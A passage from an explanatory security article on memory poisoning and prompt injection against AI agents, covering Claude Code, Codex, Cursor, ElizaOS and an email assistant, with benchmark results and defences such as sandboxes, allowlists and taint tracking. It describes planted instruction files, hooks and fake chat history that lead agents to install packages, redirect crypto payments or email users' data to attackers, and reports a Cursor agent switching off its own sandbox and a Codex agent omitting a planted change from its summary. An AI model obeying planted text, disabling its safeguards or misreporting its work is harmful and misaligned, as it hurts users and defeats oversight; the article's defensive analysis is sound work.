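The settings change added a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. This hook ran before every message, and its output went straight into the model's context. The script also edited the developer's command-line settings so that Claude Code always started with memory on, even if the developer had turned it off.

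Cisco doesn't quote the two prompts that the developer accepted. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), Claude Code's prompt since version 2.1 has asked whether the user created the project or trusts it, with "yes" as the default answer. An earlier version warned that a project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled, but Anthropic removed that option. The installation request would normally show a routine npm command, so a developer could read both prompts carefully and still not learn that the installation would edit the agent's memory.

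The script needed no extra permission because it ran as the developer, so it could change any file the developer could, inside or outside the project. The approval determined whether the installation started, but nothing limited what the installer did after that.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. The agent recommended a source file that would become part of the project's shared code, advised against the usual safer places and gave no warning. Cisco doesn't report how many times it ran either test.

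Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Planted text now has less authority over the model, which should lower P(action | retrieval), but Cisco gives no success rates from before or after the change. P(write) stays the same because a script running with the developer's permissions can still edit the memory files. Cisco doesn't describe any change to hooks.

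### How much of this is memory poisoning?

Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers and a co-lead of OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, argues in a post for OWASP that MemoryTrap fits the entry because the planted content stays in places the agent trusts and keeps influencing its work. His argument fits the later sessions, but it was ordinary malicious code that wrote the content to memory. The model did not choose to save it, and no memory manager was involved. The attacker had direct access to the store, which is the strongest of the positions described at the start.

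Someone who can run code as the developer could do harm more directly, by stealing passwords or changing the project's code. Poisoned memory is still useful to them because it remains after the repository is deleted, and security software that looks for malicious programs may ignore a text file of coding advice. The developer may also pass the bad advice on to colleagues through shared code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler describes a poisoned memory spreading to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. Cisco's own post demonstrates the attack only on one person's setup.

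OpenAI faced the same question over its coding agent, Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious package that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote a file called AGENTS.md, where coding agents look for a project's instructions. The planted instructions made Codex add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package.

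OpenAI is right about how the attacker gets in, but it gives too little weight to the summary in its answer. A developer who reviews the agent's work through that summary would be relying on the same component the attacker has manipulated.

In the MemoryTrap attack, the installer's permissions mattered more than the design of the memory. If the installer had been unable to write outside the project folder, it could not have changed the memory files, the global settings or the command-line settings. Removing persistent memory would not have stopped the attack, because the hook would still have fed the attacker's text to the model before every message.

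### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

A later case began with only text, not a malicious program. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as a long, dull set of engineering guidelines.

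Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder, but the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Websites can often save a file there without a click, although Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* says this depends on the browser and its settings. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

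Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The decision to trust the folder also covers an AGENTS.md file that a website puts there a month later.

Forever Security reproduced the attack with the customer's file, mostly using a harmless program in place of the malicious package. When a user opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Codex wrote the attacker's server into settings that apply to the whole machine, so later sessions loaded it in other folders too.

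The changed settings are much closer to persistent memory than an instruction file is, because the agent stored them in one session and loaded them in the next. An instruction file isn't persistent memory in the strict sense, because the agent didn't write it.

Claude Code was harder to mislead, and the researchers wrote a different file for it. In that file, they presented a settings change as a switch to the company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's traffic to a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Their server could also pose as the model and send Claude Code commands to run. In about a fifth of tests, they got code to run within the same session.

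Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this. These rates are hard to interpret because Help Net Security doesn't report which approval mode the researchers used or how many trials they ran. If the testers accepted every prompt, the 50% measures how often the agent attempted the change, and a careful user would block some of those attempts. If no prompts appeared, the user had no chance to intervene. Some modes never give the user that chance. For example, Backslash Security found that Codex's exec mode, intended for unattended jobs, runs commands from AGENTS.md without asking about each one.

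The attack depends on users running a coding agent in Downloads, which seems to be common. About half of Forever Security's customers do so at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. About a quarter of agent sessions also open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that plants the file. But these figures describe the customers of one company, which sells monitoring for agents and reported finding one planted file.

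Forever Security's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. Help Net Security's coverage includes no response from either vendor. The researchers concede too much, because an agent could ask again when an unfamiliar instruction file appears in a trusted folder, or refuse to follow one that came from the internet, much as operating systems already treat downloaded programs.

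### When the configuration changes after the approval

Developers also approve the MCP servers that a project defines in its configuration file. Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that the approval prompt shows the command that will start the server, but Claude Code stores only the server's name. If someone later changes the command but keeps the name, Claude Code runs the new command without asking. Belt confirmed this in versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63.

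With a memory server, this would bypass all the write controls. A developer might approve a local memory server after checking its command. A contributor could then keep the server's name but replace its program with a malicious one that returns false memories. Belt didn't test a memory server, but the approval works the same way for any project server.

Kev Breen reported a related problem in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026). The maintainer of an open-source project marks their own project folder as trusted in Claude Code. Months later, a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, which contains a new MCP server, to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts that server before they type anything or sign in.

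The two accounts differ on whether a server with a new name triggers a new prompt. Belt says it does, unless the user has already accepted all of the project's servers, but Breen saw no prompt. Different versions or settings could explain this.

Both researchers propose fixing this by having Claude Code store a hash of the configuration when the user approves it. A hash is a short value that changes whenever the configuration does. If the hash no longer matched, Claude Code would show what had changed and ask for approval again. Breen acknowledges that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hash, and that some users would click through the new prompt.

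If a memory server's command fetches the latest version of a package, the package can change while the command, and therefore the fingerprint of the configuration, stays the same. The configuration would also need to name an exact version.

### Can an approved action be a vulnerability?

Anthropic rejected both reports. It told Breen that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything the user later brings into it, including other branches, and that Microsoft's code editor VS Code works the same way. It told Belt that an attacker who can change a project's configuration already has significant trust within the project. It went further in its reply to Cisco, saying that it regards the machine's user as fully trusted, so scripts running as the user may intentionally change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

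The argument for this is sound. No program can reliably protect its files from other software with the same rights. If a vendor treated every harmful result of an approved installation as a flaw in its own product, it would be promising protection it can't deliver. Developers also know where they have to be careful when the boundary is clear.

Breen replies that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. A text editor can display a hostile file without running it, but opening an agent can start a program. Refusing trust isn't practical, because the developer then can't use the tool. Anthropic and Microsoft cited folder trust again when they declined Forever Security's reports about the browsers built into their coding tools. Weizman told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code,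 Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026).

Approval protects the user even less when the prompt names the wrong file. The security company Wiz tested six coding assistants with a project in which a harmless-looking file was a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code identified the real target in its reasoning, but its approval box showed only the harmless name. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Anthropic called the scenario "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Current versions of Claude Code warn about such links, and Anthropic says it added the warning as routine hardening before Wiz's report.

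| Case | What the user had accepted | What happened | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryTrap | A folder and an installation | The installer changed memory and settings | Took memories out of the system prompt |
| Belt | A server with a particular command | A different command ran under the same name | Closed the report as "Informative" |
| Breen | A folder | A server from a later branch started | "Working as designed" |
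| GhostApproval | An edit to a named file | The edit reached a different file | Disputed the flaw; current versions warn |

Anthropic has treated a similar case differently. Rapid7 describes a vulnerability in the version of Claude Code that Anthropic publishes to run unattended on GitHub, a site that hosts code. That version loaded MCP servers from a stranger's proposed change, much as in Breen's report. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74 by restoring the configuration from the project's existing branch. The difference in treatment is consistent with Anthropic's position, because no trust prompt appears on an unattended machine. But the fix shows that software can separate a project's established configuration from a stranger's.

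Trusting a folder has limits on a developer's own machine too. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reports that Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would turn off its permission prompts. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes two earlier flaws that let project files run commands or steal API keys when a user opened an untrusted repository. Both flaws received CVE numbers, as did a flaw in Cursor that Belt considers equivalent to the name-only approval.

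Anthropic's case is strongest for the first step of MemoryTrap, because developers know, or should know, that installing a package runs someone else's code. It is weakest for Belt's finding, where the user inspected one command and Claude Code ran another, so the approval doesn't show that the user accepted the risk. Attackers do use project files of this kind. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file in a supposed coding challenge, which its analysts linked to a known threat group.

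### How carefully do developers read the prompts?

Anthropic's argument relies on users making a real decision, and its own data cast doubt on that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax reports a much more informative test, which used commands known to be dangerous. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 of these commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

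Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but the rejection rate doesn't show that users would spot an attack in a plan, because they also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted.

The prompts in MemoryTrap were probably harder to judge than those in the test, because an ordinary installation command contains nothing suspicious. The developer would have had to inspect the scripts inside the packages to spot the danger, and few people do that for every project they try. Showing a tool's inputs, as the MCP specification advises, would not reveal the danger either, because the input would only be the installation command.

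### Letting a classifier approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Before that, Claude Code asked the user about every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews these actions in the user's place and sorts them into safe and risky. Auto mode remains optional for Enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud platform.

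The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. On these figures, replacing a tired reviewer with the classifier is a clear improvement. However, Anthropic sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

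The remaining 11% is a bigger problem with attackers than with accidents, because an attacker can try different wordings on their own copy of Claude Code until one passes, then use it on everyone. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which a coding agent in automatic mode ran a hostile program because a project's ordinary documentation recommended it.

Like a developer, a classifier may see only a routine installation command and have little reason to block it. The script that rewrites the memory runs later, outside the agent. Neither Cisco nor Forever Security reports testing its attack against auto mode.

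Forcepoint's proposal to ask users only about risky memories could be extended to coding agents. The classifier would handle routine commands, but the agent would always show the user any change that outlasts the session, such as one to its memory, instruction files, hooks or MCP servers. These changes are much rarer than commands, so each prompt would stand out more.

### What a sandbox would have stopped

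A sandbox restricts what a program can read, change or contact, whatever the model decides and whatever the user approves. A common arrangement lets commands write only inside the current project's folder. Applied to the cases above, it would give mixed results:

| Case | What the attack changed | Would the sandbox block it? |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryTrap | Memory and settings outside the project | Yes |
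| Downloads file, Codex | Settings for the whole machine | Yes |
| Downloads file, Claude Code | Settings in the folder itself | No, unless it protects those files |
| NVIDIA's package | The project's instruction file | No, unless it protects that file |
| Belt's changed command | The project's configuration, through a contributor | No, the change arrives with the code |

None of these researchers ran this comparison, so the answers are inferred from where each attack wrote its changes. They suggest that a sandbox should also make instruction and settings files inside the project read-only. The agent could still propose edits, which a separate program would apply after the user had seen them.

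Blocking internet access helps prevent the theft of data and login tokens, but it doesn't stop an agent from adding bad code. In NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access but still followed the planted instructions and added the delay to the program.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Developers who don't want to do this can turn on a mode that skips all permission checks, but Anthropic describes that mode as unsafe in most situations.

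The agent also shouldn't be able to turn off its own sandbox. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off, although nothing on the page had told it to, and the command ran on the next try. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever Security reported it.

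## Crypto agents that take payment details from memory: ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that can control a cryptocurrency wallet, trade, and talk to people on platforms such as Discord and X. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) showed that a message on Discord could change who received a payment that someone else requested on X. Nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency payment, whereas a developer can usually restore a file that a coding agent has damaged. According to Tech Brew (2025), the researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, chose ElizaOS because it was the most popular open-source agent framework in crypto.

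### From a question about flowers to a misdirected payment

ElizaOS keeps the conversations of all its users, on all platforms, in one database, and loads recent history into the model's context when it handles a request. This helps a group that manages a shared fund, because the agent can remind members of what they decided earlier. As with MINJA, it also lets one user write to the memory that the agent uses for everyone else. The attack went as follows:

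1. The attacker sends the agent a message on Discord. Most of it imitates the agent's own history, with invented lines from an administrator, other users and the agent itself, all agreeing that payments should go to the attacker's address. The message ends with a question about flowers.
2. The agent answers only the question, but ElizaOS stores the whole message.
3. On X, a user asks the agent to send 0.001 ether to an address that they give in full.
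4. ElizaOS loads the shared history, and the model treats the invented lines as real. It gives the attacker's address to the payment plugin, which makes the transfer.

The attacker only needed to be able to message the agent on Discord. The user on X made an ordinary request that named the right recipient. ElizaOS hides the wallet's private keys from the model, but this didn't prevent the attack, because the model could still use the plugin to send a payment. The plugin had no independent way to check what the user had asked for.

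The agent's reply on X included the attacker's address, and about 25 seconds later the agent reported that the transfer had succeeded. An attentive user might have noticed the address, but the agent had not asked for approval and offered no way to stop the payment.

The researchers made the request on X about a minute after planting the text, so the demonstration doesn't show how long planted text keeps working. The database survives restarts, but newer messages might push the planted one out of the recent history that the agent loads. But ElizaOS also stores successful transactions, so the agent could use one misdirected payment as a model for the next. Patlan and colleagues did not test either possibility.

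### Test money and real money

The payment was on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no real value. In another memory attack, Patlan and colleagues edited an agent's database directly and redirected a payment on a test network for Cosmos, a different group of blockchains.

They did get an agent to send real funds, but without using its memory. They asked it in a reply on X to transfer ether to their "other account", and it paid them on the main Ethereum network. These were all single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attacks work.

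The real payment also shows how loose the agent's permissions were. If an agent pays any stranger who asks, an attacker doesn't need to poison its memory. Memory became more useful to the attacker after the researchers told the model to treat posts on X as untrusted data, which stopped the simple request. But this defence failed when the wallet's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. The earlier payment apparently led the model to treat the new one as normal, so even an accurate memory can weaken a defence that relies on the model's judgement.

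Users of crypto agents have since lost money, though no loss is known to have come from memory poisoning. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that an attacker accessed 14 wallets belonging to users of Bankr, a trading agent. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed the trust between Bankr's bot and the chatbot Grok, while one victim suspected that the attacker had obtained private keys, and neither explanation involves a false memory.

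### What CrAIBench measured

To measure how often such attacks succeed, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 attacks. In the conference version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues divide the tasks into basic blockchain operations such as transfers (32 tasks), trading (94), and group votes and digital collectibles (40). They tested four models on the 135 tasks that require several steps, using 564 attacks.

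They put the same core text either in data the agent read during the task (a prompt attack) or in a block of retrieved memory (a memory attack). They also compared three system prompts. The default had no specific warning about attacks, a "secure" version warned the model about risky instructions in memory and tool results, and a "confirmation" version told the model to get the user's explicit agreement before any transaction. All three marked retrieved content as data.

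The table pools the success rates across the three groups of tasks:

| Model | Default: prompt / memory | Secure: prompt / memory | Confirmation: prompt / memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% / 93% | 58% / 92% | 18% / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% / 95% | 29% / 77% | 5% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% / 78% | 13% / 64% | 13% / 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% / 75% | 1% / 51% | 1% / 40% |

Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was almost equally vulnerable to prompt attacks and planted memories. Adding a warning helped far more against the prompt attacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all prompt attacks even without a warning, but still followed most of the planted memories. Patlan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks to the model treating its own history as reliable.

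Part of the difference may instead come from where the benchmark puts the planted memory. In the printed sample run, it arrives as a user message, while other outside data arrives as the result of a tool call. Models generally give user messages more authority than tool results. The risk is still realistic, since Bedrock puts its session summaries in the system prompt, but an agent that loads memories as tool results might be less vulnerable.

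CrAIBench also places every planted memory directly in the model's context, so its rates measure how often an agent acts on a planted memory once it has been retrieved, P(action | retrieval), not how often the whole attack succeeds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

### Detectors and extra training

Three programs for detecting prompt injections helped only modestly when the researchers added them to GPT-4o with the secure prompt. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. DataSentinel barely reduced the attacks' success and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the programs miss planted memories because these look like records of something the agent has already accepted rather than commands.

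Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, worked much better than a defensive prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 harmless requests. Attack success fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, compared with 55.4% for the defensive prompt, and the model completed slightly more harmless tasks than before.

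This result comes from 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks. The attacks resembled those in the training data, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapted to the new model. Even a 1.7% success rate could be too high for irreversible payments if an attacker can keep trying.

### Retrieved in nearly every trial, followed in one of eleven

A 2026 Stanford student project found a much lower rate of harm after retrieval. Three students trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write false memories for a simulated finance assistant running on Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks changed facts such as the user's rent, salary or landlord. The students then asked the assistant about those facts and checked whether it gave the false value.

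The assistant retrieved the false memory in 96.5% of 600 trials but used the false value in only 53 (8.83%). Even if all 53 followed a retrieval, the assistant used the false value in about 9% of the trials in which it had the false memory in its context.

| Fact that the attacker changed | Times the assistant gave the false value, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Salary | 24 |
| Rent | 19 |
| Account that pays the rent | 9 |
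| Recipient of the rent | 1 |
| Subscription price | 0 |
| Budget goal | 0 |

Of these, the recipient is the most similar to the address in the ElizaOS attack, and the assistant got it wrong only once. The overall rate was probably low partly because the assistant often had correct information to compare with the false memory. When it could see part of the user's transaction record, it gave the false value in 6.8% of trials, compared with 10.7% when it couldn't.

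These figures don't contradict CrAIBench, which used hostile instructions and different models. The students tested one small assistant that only answered questions. They also gave the attacker direct write access, so their figures don't account for the chance that a real memory manager would reject the entry. But the project shows why a retrieval rate can be a poor estimate of harm, and why an agent should check payment details against a reliable record.

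### Who should limit the agent?

Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded to the study by comparing the framework to a set of buttons on a web page. He argued that the people who deploy an agent should limit it to a short list of approved actions, just as a website's developer shouldn't give visitors a button that runs malicious code.

This is good advice for an agent that doesn't need to send money. Removing the transfer tool would also have prevented the payment to a stranger on X. But an agent that makes payments for its users needs that tool, so its list of permitted actions would include "transfer". Because the memory attack changed only the recipient, the list would let the false payment through.

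Operators are responsible for an agent's permissions, but the framework's developers also influence what operators can control. ElizaOS mixed different users' messages in one memory and could not verify who had written the history it loaded. Holding operators responsible would be more reasonable if the framework kept users' histories separate by default and checked payment details outside the model.

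### Four ways to choose the recipient

In the ElizaOS demonstration, the user typed the recipient's address. The payment plugin could have compared that address with the one in the model's transfer request and refused to pay if they differed. This check would have stopped the attack without a list or an approval prompt, as long as the plugin received the user's original message directly.

Users don't always give an address, though. In an invented example, someone asks an agent to pay Anna her share of the rent, and the agent takes her address from memory, where an attacker has planted a false one. The agent uses the false address in 30 of 100 such payments. Suppose that users reject a payment to the false address only if the approval prompt gives them a reason to, and that even then they accept one in five.

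| Design | What the user can check | Payments that reach the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient from memory, no approval | Nothing before the payment | 30 |
| Approval showing only the amount | The amount, which is correct | 30 |
| Approval showing the recipient and where the address came from | An unfamiliar source for Anna's address | 6 |
| Recipients limited to a list that the agent can't edit | No check needed for each payment | 0 |

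**An approval prompt that shows only the amount** would let the user notice if the agent tried to send too much but, like the bare payment request in the supplier example, it wouldn't reveal a changed recipient.

**Approval showing the recipient and its source.** An Ethereum address has 42 characters, and few people would recognise Anna's. The approval prompt should therefore also highlight any difference from the address the user last paid, and show which account and platform the new address came from and when.

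The payment program should produce this prompt from the actual transfer request, because a prompt written by the model may present the attacker's address as Anna's. d'Oleire Uquillas writes in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a Princeton article about the study, that the tested agents could ask for permission and still offer the attacker's address as the default.

The program also can't rely on names inside the stored text. The planted Discord message contained lines that appeared to come from an administrator, but one ordinary account had sent them all. A useful provenance record would take the sender's identity from Discord.

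When an agent has many users, the wallet's owner should approve a payment, even if someone else requested it. Patlan and colleagues suggest confirming risky actions through a separate channel, such as email or a notification on the owner's phone. This would keep an attacker on X from answering the confirmation request.

The figure of six misdirected payments assumes that users read the prompt. If they were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's test, who let through 86% of dangerous commands, the number would rise to about 26.

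Instructing the model to ask for approval is an even weaker defense. With CrAIBench's confirmation prompt, GPT-4o completed only 25 of 135 harmless tasks, down from 122 with the default prompt, probably because no user was there to answer. Yet 48% of memory attacks succeeded, which suggests that the model often acted without waiting for approval. Some planted memories claimed that the user had already approved the action. Such a claim would not affect a payment program that acts only after receiving the owner's approval.

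### Keeping the list out of memory

A recipient allowlist works like the list of allowed sites for the travel agent's web tool, except that the payment program checks the recipient and the list is easier to keep short.

The list of approved recipients fails if the agent keeps it in its own memory. An attacker who can plant a false address for Anna can also plant an entry that marks the address as approved. The agent would then compare one false memory with another and find that they match. A separate file has the same weakness if the agent has a tool to edit it. The owner should have to sign in to a separate program to add a recipient, and the payment program should read the list without going through the model.

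The list should also link each address to a name. If it holds only addresses, someone already on it, such as a former landlord, could plant their own address in the agent's memory as Anna's and receive money meant for her. The names would let the program detect the mismatch, provided it takes Anna's name from the user's request.

Patlan and colleagues object that allowlists are impractical for people who often deal with new addresses. An attacker may also alter the list or trick a user into altering it. They want manual confirmation to be a last resort because it defeats the purpose of an automated agent, and would rather train models to act with the care of a financial professional. d'Oleire Uquillas considers fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every payment, clunky but the best protection available now.

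For payments, d'Oleire Uquillas has the stronger case, because a fixed rule still works when the model is wrong. Under such a rule, an agent could pay established recipients automatically, up to a daily limit, and ask the owner only before adding a new recipient, which would keep prompts rare. Training could reduce the number of false requests that reach this check.

A recipient list doesn't protect other details that an agent takes from memory. Patlan and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction to copy another trader's deals with 50 times leverage, which means trading mostly with borrowed money. The user has asked for the trade and the exchange is legitimate, but a small fall in price could wipe out the user's stake. Preventing this would require a separate limit on leverage, which the agent also shouldn't be able to change.

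## An email assistant with rules on what it may store and send

A list of approved recipients works better for payments than for email. Most people pay the same few accounts, but an email assistant that could write only to known contacts couldn't answer a new customer. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four other rules, which restrict what an email assistant may store or when it may send. For each rule, the paper measured how often an attack still succeeded and how much ordinary work the rule prevented.

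### A memory that waits for a topic

The attacker sends one email and then only has to wait:

1. The email looks like a notice about the assistant's capabilities. It claims that whenever the user discusses a certain subject, such as their finances, the assistant should send the user's message to a particular address.
2. The user asks the assistant to read the inbox, and the text enters the assistant's memory.
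3. The user has any number of unrelated conversations, and nothing happens.
4. The user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income and employer. The assistant loads the planted text, emails the user's message to the attacker, and answers the question.

In the New Mexico study, the email about a new colleague worked only when the user asked the assistant to send a proposal. In this attack, the user doesn't ask it to send anything. The delay also helps the attacker, because most conversations contain little worth stealing, but one about debts, diagnoses or identity numbers can be used for fraud or blackmail.

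The attack leaves some visible signs. In the example that Piet and colleagues print, the assistant tells the user that it has logged the inquiry under security protocols. But this message sounds routine, and the attacker's Gmail address contains the user's first name. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the assistant still completed the user's task in 78% to 90% of the attacked sessions.

### Tools and memory designs

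The paper counts six email tools but names only five. Hostile text comes in through the two that read email, one by returning the whole inbox and the other by searching it. Data leaves through the other three, which send a new message, reply to an email or forward one.

The researchers combined this assistant with four kinds of memory:

| Design | What it stores | What it loads |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Entries that the model saves with a memory tool | The whole list, every time |
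| Mem0 | Facts that a second model extracts from each exchange and merges with older facts | The ten facts closest to the user's message |
| RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) | Both sides of each conversation, in chunks of 512 characters | The eight closest chunks |
| Context | The full history of conversations | As much recent history as fits in the model's context |

The researchers assumed the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, memory design and tools, but not the model's weights. They generated the hostile emails with an automated search in which one language model proposed variants, a program tried each on a test assistant, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10 and explained what had gone wrong. The search ran separately for each combination of topic, memory design and defence, so it could adapt the attacks to each defence.

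The cases covered five topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. For each topic and memory design, the researchers ran the search on one training case and tested the best email on four new cases with different names and wording. Each success rate is therefore based on 20 cases, so a single case changes it by five percentage points.

### How long the planted text stayed active

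Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. In these tests, 100 harmless sessions separated the hostile email from the sensitive conversation. The researchers also tested shorter gaps on Gemini and found that success did not steadily decline as the number of sessions grew.

The attack's success rates depended on the order of the 100 harmless conversations, which the researchers shuffled 20 times for the RAG and context designs. With context memory, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the 20 orderings but much less often in the other six. The 100% reported for Gemini with context memory is therefore typical but not guaranteed.

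Context memory should also lose the planted text eventually, as newer conversations push it out. In a separate test of ordinary recall, Gemini with context memory recalled nothing from before the latest million or so tokens (words or parts of words). The 100 sessions were apparently too short to push the planted text out.

The printed example may also make it easier to get hostile text into memory than it would be in daily use. Its user asks the assistant to print the exact contents of all unread emails. The assistant's answer therefore includes the hostile text word for word, and every design except the explicit list then processes that answer for storage. If the other tests used similar requests, the results may overstate the risk to someone who only asks for a summary.

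Piet and colleagues also tried the emails written for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with RAG, 35% with context memory, 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. The researchers expect that emails tuned to GPT-5 would do better, but considered the search for them too expensive to run.

### Four rules and their results

A memory system that stores only user messages discards the assistant's answers and all tool results before saving, so the text of an email never reaches the store. The researchers didn't apply this rule to the explicit list, because the model writes those entries and a hostile email can influence what it writes. The rule also wouldn't stop the prefilled links that Microsoft found, since their text arrives as the user's own message.

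Under a stricter rule, the assistant stores nothing after it has read untrusted content. When the assistant calls a reading tool, a program outside the model sets a flag, and the memory system ignores all writes until the session ends.

Cutting entries to 80 characters is meant to disrupt retrieval. The planted text needs both a trigger (the topic) and an instruction (where to send the message). The limit may cut off one of them or split them into separate chunks, so the assistant loads the topic without the instruction. This rule doesn't apply to context memory, which has no separate entries.

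Taint tracking lets the assistant store and load anything, but blocks the sending tools in any session that untrusted content has reached, including through memory.

In the tables below, each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the assistant's average success on seven types of ordinary task.

**Gemini 3.1 Pro**

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
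| Store only user messages | n/a | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | n/a |
| Taint tracking | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

**GPT-5-mini**

| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% / 62% | 85% / 80% | 80% / 99% | 60% / 84% |
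| Store only user messages | n/a | 0% / 69% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 71% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 0% / 51% | 0% / 62% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 60% |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 0% / 53% | 0% / 76% | 15% / 88% | n/a |
| Taint tracking | 0% / 40% | 0% / 54% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 58% |

The 80-character limit was the weakest defence. With Gemini and the explicit list, it made the assistant less useful without weakening the attack, because the search found instructions short enough to fit.

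Some attacks on Gemini succeeded even when the memory system stored nothing after reading email. The hostile email was still in the inbox, so the assistant may have read it again during the sensitive conversation. Gemini with no memory also leaked the user's message in one case out of 20, which supports this explanation.

With only 20 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The zeros for taint tracking are stronger evidence than the other zeros in the tables because they also follow from its rules.

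### What the assistant can no longer do

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for Gemini with RAG:

| Task | No defence | Only user messages | Nothing after reading email | 80 characters | Taint tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after a very long gap | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
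| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that involved email | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Send a reply using a memory from an email session | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
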